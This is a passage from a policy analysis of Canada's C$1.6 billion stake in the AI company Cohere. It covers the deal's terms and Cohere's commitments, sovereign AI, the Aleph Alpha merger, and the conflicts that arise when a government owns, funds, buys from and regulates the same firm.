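The government's share could differ from 4.4%. If Cohere raised only C$5 billion, the company would be worth about C$33.8 billion after the round, and C$1.6 billion would buy 4.7% of it. If the government stopped after paying half, it would own about 2.2%. It could also get fewer shares for its later payments if Cohere's value rises, unless the contract fixed the share price in October. The government's percentage would also shrink whenever Cohere issued new shares to raise money or buy another company. For example, issuing 10% more shares would reduce 4.4% to 4.0%.

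The price is almost three times what investors paid in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, according to Cohere, its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing contracts) grew to more than 2.65 times its earlier level. The valuation has therefore risen roughly in line with sales, which is some reassurance that the government did not simply buy when enthusiasm was at its peak, though the September price may itself have been too high.

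### What Cohere promised in return

Cohere made several commitments as part of the investment:

- create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates
- continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

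The computing pledge is slightly larger than the government's total investment. Cohere needs a lot of computing regardless, so the pledge may have more effect on where it buys computing than on how much it buys. Its C$309 million deal with Bell would cover about 18% of the pledge, if the government counts it. The published wording requires the infrastructure to be in Canada but does not require a Canadian supplier, so Cohere could apparently meet part of the pledge by renting more capacity from CoreWeave in Cambridge. That could revive the dispute over the C$240 million.

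The jobs pledge is easier to check, although the government has not published its starting count of technical staff. Jobs that Cohere adds by buying a Canadian company might or might not count as new. Trinh also reports that Cohere plans to invest C$4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. That investment is not among the commitments the government listed, so the government may have no way to enforce it.

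The merger with Aleph Alpha makes it more important to keep Cohere's headquarters and incorporation in Canada. Karadeglija reports that Cohere has said the company will be "anchored in" both Germany and Canada. The pledge on headquarters and incorporation has no stated end date, unlike the targets for jobs and computing. It is narrower than Carney's assurance that Cohere will "stay Canadian", because a company can keep its head office in Toronto while foreign investors own most of its shares and much of its research takes place abroad.

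### The terms that remain secret

The staged payments are the government's main means of enforcement, since Ottawa can presumably withhold the next one if Cohere falls behind. This leverage shrinks with each payment and ends with the last, which could come well before the 2030 deadlines. The government has not published the payment schedule, the milestones for each stage, or any penalty for missing them, and it has not promised to publish Cohere's progress reports.

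The government also has not announced which federal body will hold the shares. It could be ISED or a Crown corporation, which is a state-owned company with its own board. The choice affects who would vote the shares and decide when to sell them. If ISED held them, the department that develops AI policy and runs Cohere's subsidy would also manage the investment. Using a Crown corporation would partly separate managing the investment from ISED's other roles.

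The rights attached to the shares are also unknown. A 4.4% stake would not normally give its owner control, but investors can negotiate a board seat or a veto over a sale of the company. Investors in large private rounds often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Cohere were later sold for C$10 billion, a 4.4% stake in ordinary shares would bring the government about C$440 million. With typical preferred shares, it could recover the full C$1.6 billion, provided the price covered the claims of other investors with the same or better rights. Carney's phrase "commercial basis" suggests that Canada received terms similar to those of the private investors, but the government has not confirmed this.

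Venture capitalists told BetaKit that they still had many questions about the milestones and how much control the government would have. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the Conservatives called on 2 November for the terms to be made public. Some secrecy is normal in a private financing, since competitors could learn from a company's sales targets, but that does not explain why the government cannot name the shareholder or state whether it has a vote.

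François-Philippe Champagne, now finance minister, defended the investment that evening, three days before the 2026 budget was due. He called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" and said he expected the state to become more involved in strategic industries. Speaking with Soltys (2026) after the budget in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Solomon described the investment as part of a strategy to keep AI companies in Canada. Ministers have not made clear where the money for the shares will come from. Governments normally record shares bought at a fair price as an asset in their budgets, so the purchase would add to federal borrowing without immediately increasing the deficit. The accounts would show a loss only if the shares lost value.

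### How the stake differs from the earlier contribution

The two forms of support expose taxpayers to different risks.

| | Contribution agreed in 2025 | Equity investment announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | C$240 million | C$1.6 billion |
| Use | Part of a C$725 million project for compute and annotators | Models, computing and staff across the company |
| What Canada gets | Repayment of part, if Cohere meets certain conditions | Shares |
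| If Cohere fails | Possibly nothing back | Shares that may be worthless |
| If Cohere doubles in value | No more than the repayable part | A stake worth about twice as much, before any new shares |
| When money comes back | On an unpublished schedule, under an agreement that runs to 2049 | When the government sells, or if Cohere pays dividends |

With equity, Canadians would share in Cohere's success, as Asaria wanted, but the government would also have more than six times as much money at risk. If it borrowed the C$1.6 billion at 3.5% a year and held the shares for ten years, they would have to be worth about C$2.3 billion for taxpayers to break even. If Cohere issued no new shares in that time, the whole company would have to be worth about C$50 billion.

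## Is it sound policy for Canada to back one AI company?

Carney presented the C$1.6 billion as a commercial investment, but a government could earn a return from shares in almost any successful company. The case for choosing Cohere therefore depends on what else Canada gets, above all an AI supplier that no foreign power controls.

### Does backing Cohere make Canada less dependent on others?

The government has only recently defined sovereign AI, and so far only for one programme. On 26 November 2026, Solomon announced that the AI Compute Access Fund would grow to C$1 billion. It will cover up to 80% of eligible computing costs for a company that buys from a "sovereign" provider, and up to 50% for one that buys from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. Both kinds of purchase previously qualified for 67%, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre,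 2026). The new conditions, quoted in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026), require a sovereign provider to be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", run its computers in Canada, and process and store data there.

This strongly favours sovereign providers. On a C$10 million bill, the customer pays C$2 million if the provider is sovereign and C$5 million if it is not. Unless officials limit prices, a Canadian provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times the foreign price before its customers would save money by switching.

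CoreWeave would not qualify because it is an American company. A start-up that rents CoreWeave's machines in Cambridge could claim 50% at most, so the C$240 million helped Cohere make a purchase that the government now treats as second best. Cohere sells models rather than computing, and an ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that the definition applies strictly to the fund, but it is still a useful test for Cohere. The company is incorporated in Canada and has promised to remain so. It is harder to tell whether it has "ultimate Canadian ownership", because its investors include Nvidia and Schwarz Group and it has not published a full list of its shareholders and their stakes.

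No plausible investment would end Canada's reliance on foreign chips, which Geist calls largely unavoidable. At a conference in September, Michael Pelosi of Cohere and John Weigelt of Microsoft said Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control and not try to build everything at home (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). The advice is sensible, but it also suits both speakers' employers, since a Canadian model running in an American company's data centre would be consistent with it.

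Cohere can help most with the model itself. If an American supplier withdrew its service, by choice or on the US government's orders, a department that used the supplier's model over the internet would lose access at once, but one with a Cohere model on its own servers could keep using it.

Private installation also helps protect data from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data a company holds abroad. Geist explains that the law applies to a company, whoever owns it, if it has enough links to the United States for a court there to bind it and has possession, custody or control of the records. Cohere has American offices, so being Canadian would not necessarily protect data that it held, but it can't hand over data that only the customer has. Departments that buy Cohere's tools as a service from Bell get less protection, since Bell owns an American internet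 provider, Ziply Fiber, and might also be under a US court's jurisdiction.

Several foreign developers publish their models' weights, so a department could download a model and run it on its own servers, where nobody else could switch it off. Compared with that option, Cohere offers a supplier that is subject to Canadian courts, will fix faults and produce the next version, and can be asked by officials about its training methods. These advantages have some value, but less than access to AI itself, which a department could have without Cohere.

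TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and spy agencies, was already supplying Cohere's models to its own customers. Canadians may have good reasons to dislike this, but selling to an American company does not make Canada dependent on it. The arrangement would matter for sovereignty only if Cohere depended on Palantir's business, and Cohere does not publish its sales by customer.

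### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere signed a binding agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha on 16 September 2026, five months after announcing the plan. Cohere says the combined company will keep its name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's chief executives, will become chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer.

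Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha (*Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). As of September, the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. Schwarz Group, which is leading Cohere's funding round, already owned shares in Aleph Alpha. At October's valuation, its earlier pledge of €500 million (about C$800 million) would buy about 2.2% of Cohere, half of Canada's maximum stake. Schwarz would also get whatever it receives for its Aleph Alpha shares.

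Germany also wants influence over Cohere. In late November, its digital ministry confirmed that the German government would take a stake in the company for a symbolic one euro, with extensive special rights, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. Cohere is to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The German government is also considering a larger stake.

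Cohere has made promises to both the Canadian and German governments, and it can probably keep them while it is growing. But if it had to close a research group or choose a country for its next large computing contract, each government would want the decision to favour its own country. Cohere's assurance to Canada that it will keep a Canadian headquarters would not settle the matter, since it plans to have a headquarters in each country.

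The merger may still be good for Canada. Cohere has to keep paying for new models, and Canada is a small market. German customers would share the cost and make Cohere less dependent on American buyers. BetaKit describes Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. Canada would rely partly on Germany, an ally, when it might otherwise rely wholly on the United States. That is a reasonable aim for a middle-sized country, but it would give Canada less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

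### Would Cohere leave without public money?

Solomon told Soltys that his job was to give AI companies reasons to stay. The worry that they will leave comes from Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies from Toronto that BetaKit counts among Canada's lost champions.

Tenstorrent started in Toronto in 2016, moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023, and is now seeking Canadian money again. *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* (McIntyre, 2026) found that the company had met federal officials five times in six months, apparently presenting itself as a Canadian alternative to Nvidia. Export Development Canada, a federal Crown corporation, had already invested in Tenstorrent in December 2024, after the move, but this public shareholding did not bring the headquarters back. If Ottawa now gives Tenstorrent contracts meant for Canadian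 companies, other companies will learn that they can leave Canada and lose little by doing so.

Cohere also has more to lose by moving to the United States than a chip designer, which can sell the same chip from Texas as from Toronto. Many governments and banks are drawn to Cohere mainly because it is not American, so moving to California would make its product less attractive to them. Cohere was not short of money either, since private investors are due to supply at least 77% of the current round.

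A foreign takeover is a more realistic danger, but Ottawa could already defend against one before it bought any shares. The Investment Canada Act lets ministers review foreign investments and block those that threaten national security. The Act is less useful if the head office stays in Toronto while senior staff and research gradually move to Berlin. Cohere's pledges to Ottawa could help in that case, particularly the one on technical jobs.

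Canada may not have needed to spend C$1.6 billion to get these promises, since Germany obtained broadly similar ones for one euro. The comparison makes Germany's deal look better than it was, because Cohere probably needed German approval to buy Aleph Alpha, and Canada will get shares as well as promises. Still, it shows that a government can sometimes bargain for jobs and research without paying for a large stake. The case for Canada's investment therefore depends on its financial return or on what the extra money lets Cohere build.

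### Is this a good use of the money?

Champagne defends the policy by arguing that size matters in strategic industries, that other countries support their own AI companies, and that the state must "be there to support them", as BetaKit quoted him in November. Size clearly matters in AI, where training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power.

It is unclear how much Ottawa's money added to Cohere's size. If Cohere raises all the money it is seeking, C$5.4 billion will come from investors other than Ottawa. Mistral, its closest rival, raised €3 billion (about C$4.8 billion) in September. Cohere would therefore have raised more than Mistral without federal money, provided the other investors had still come. Some may have joined because Ottawa did, but neither Cohere nor the government has shown how many.

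BetaKit calculates that the commitment nearly equals what the government recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital. The enlarged compute fund is open to smaller companies, though, and the government has also pledged 500 megawatts of sovereign computing, about nine times the capacity of the Cambridge expansion. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to start-ups being crowded out of the competition for computing power. Shared computing has an advantage over a stake in one company because it stays useful whichever start-up succeeds.

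Private investors are buying in the same round as the government, which weakens the usual objection to picking winners, that officials know less than investors about which companies will do well. Research offers some support for this arrangement. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in many countries and found that those with both public and private backers raised more money, and were more likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange, than those with private backers alone. Most of those companies were far smaller than Cohere.

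Other studies are less encouraging about backing a single large company. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, studied medium and large Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007. They found that state support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive industries or was spread across many firms in an industry. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, used changes in which British areas were eligible for investment subsidies to estimate the subsidies' effects. They found that small firms hired more people, while large firms took the money and did not expand. Both studies concern subsidies, mostly in manufacturing, so they are better evidence about the C$240 million than about the shares. Still, they suggest Ottawa should ask what Cohere will do that it would not have done anyway.

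The stronger objection seems to me the political one, that a government that has called a company its champion finds it hard to stop paying. Quebec put US$1 billion into Bombardier's C Series airliner in 2016. Two years later Airbus took control of the programme without paying cash for its majority share, and Quebec has since written down much of its investment. Airbus still assembles the aircraft near Montréal, so Quebec kept jobs and a factory but lost the Canadian champion. Ottawa could face the same outcome with Cohere. Jim Balsillie, who once co-led the maker of the BlackBerry, favours strategic public investment in principle but argues that the Cohere deal undermines the case for it.

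Independent results give little reason to expect the combined company to rival OpenAI and Anthropic soon, though Weinbach said in September that it could. Command A, Cohere's main model of March 2025, entered LMArena's public ranking in 13th place. LMArena's visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so the ranking measures people's preferences more than a model's abilities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere and several universities, also argued that big companies had tested many private versions there and published only their best scores. Thirteenth place was respectable for a company of Cohere's size, but it was not at the frontier, and the leading American models have improved greatly since.

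Cohere can answer that its customers don't need the most capable model. It designed Command A to run on two AI chips, which matters to a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines. For summarising files or searching a bank's documents, a cheap and private model may well be the better purchase. The right comparison is then with the free models that a hospital could install itself. General rankings don't settle that comparison, but the government could test the models on its own documents before paying each instalment. If the government is instead paying for a rival to OpenAI, success is much less likely.

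### Can one government be owner, funder, customer and regulator?

Soltys reports that Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group started by technology entrepreneurs, objects to the federal government becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the firms it backs. These roles conflict because each gives officials a reason to perform another badly.

Ministers who want to show that the investment in Cohere is working would be tempted to overpay the company for government contracts. If a department overpaid by C$10 million a year and investors valued Cohere at 20 times its sales, the extra revenue would add C$200 million to the company's value and C$8.8 million to a 4.4% federal stake. That paper gain would nearly match the C$10 million taxpayers had spent, but it would disappear if investors changed their minds.

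Ownership also weakens the government's hold as a funder, because publicly withholding an instalment would lower the value of the shares it already has.

Safety is the most worrying case. A rule requiring outside audits might delay a Cohere product, and a bad test result might scare off customers. If either cut the company's value by 10%, a fully paid federal stake would lose C$160 million. That is small relative to the federal budget, and a sensible official would not tolerate a dangerous model to save it. Embarrassment is probably a bigger influence, because a minister who has praised Cohere as a national champion will be reluctant to announce that its model failed a test. The institute that would run the test is part of ISED.

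Ownership could also help safety. Large investors often receive information that the public does not, and Canada could have asked for incident reports or early access to models as a condition of investing. The published commitments include neither. Information that companies give shareholders is also usually confidential, so a regulator might not be free to use it.

Some safeguards already exist. The Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament, not to a minister. The Auditor General can examine the spending, and a losing bidder can challenge a federal contract before the Canadian International Trade Tribunal. Departments must also assess the effects of systems that make or support decisions about people. These safeguards protect privacy, public money and fair treatment, but none covers whether a new Cohere model is safe to release. The company decides that itself under a voluntary code. The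 state's role as an owner has grown, but its regulation of AI remains weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes Canada as having traded comprehensive AI legislation for sovereign capacity and targeted laws.

Solomon's argument about keeping companies in Canada explains why the government wants shares, but it doesn't address how to separate the people who manage those shares from the people who oversee Cohere. He was also reluctant to interfere in Cohere's business decisions during the CoreWeave dispute. A shareholder that keeps its distance is less likely to meddle, but it is also less likely to ask hard questions about safety.

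It would help to have a separate owner hold the Cohere shares. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a Crown corporation that answers to the finance minister, could do this, as it already does for the Trans Mountain pipeline. But even a separate regulator can come under pressure. In 2007 Canada's nuclear safety commission kept a reactor at Chalk River shut because the operator, a federal Crown corporation, had not connected required backup pumps. The reactor made medical isotopes, which soon ran short. Parliament passed a law to restart it, and the government dismissed the commission's president, Linda Keen, the next month. One minister was responsible for both the operator and the regulator. The government was responding to a real emergency, not simply protecting its property, but the case shows how exposed regulators are to pressure when the government needs what they regulate.

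### Should Canada build public AI instead?

In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), the American security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that Canada instead spend public money on models developed by public institutions as a public service. Their example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers published the weights, training data and methods, so anyone can inspect the model or build on it.

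This would deal with several of the complaints about Cohere. The public would own what it paid for, no foreign investor could buy it, and a hospital or start-up could use it without a contract. Canada already has much of what it would need, including strong AI institutes in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton and up to C$1 billion set aside for public supercomputers.

Keeping such a model up to date would be harder than building it. A public lab would have to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more, and ask the government for more money every time the model fell behind. Apertus did well among fully open models but did not match the best commercial ones. Departments also need someone to install and support the software, which is much of what Cohere sells. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, so a Canadian public model would still depend on foreign hardware, as Cohere does.

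Public ownership would not remove the conflict of roles either. The government would own all of the developer instead of about 4%, and would still be its funder, customer and regulator. Publishing everything would let outsiders check the work, which is an advantage over Cohere, but nobody could then recall the model if they found something dangerous in it.
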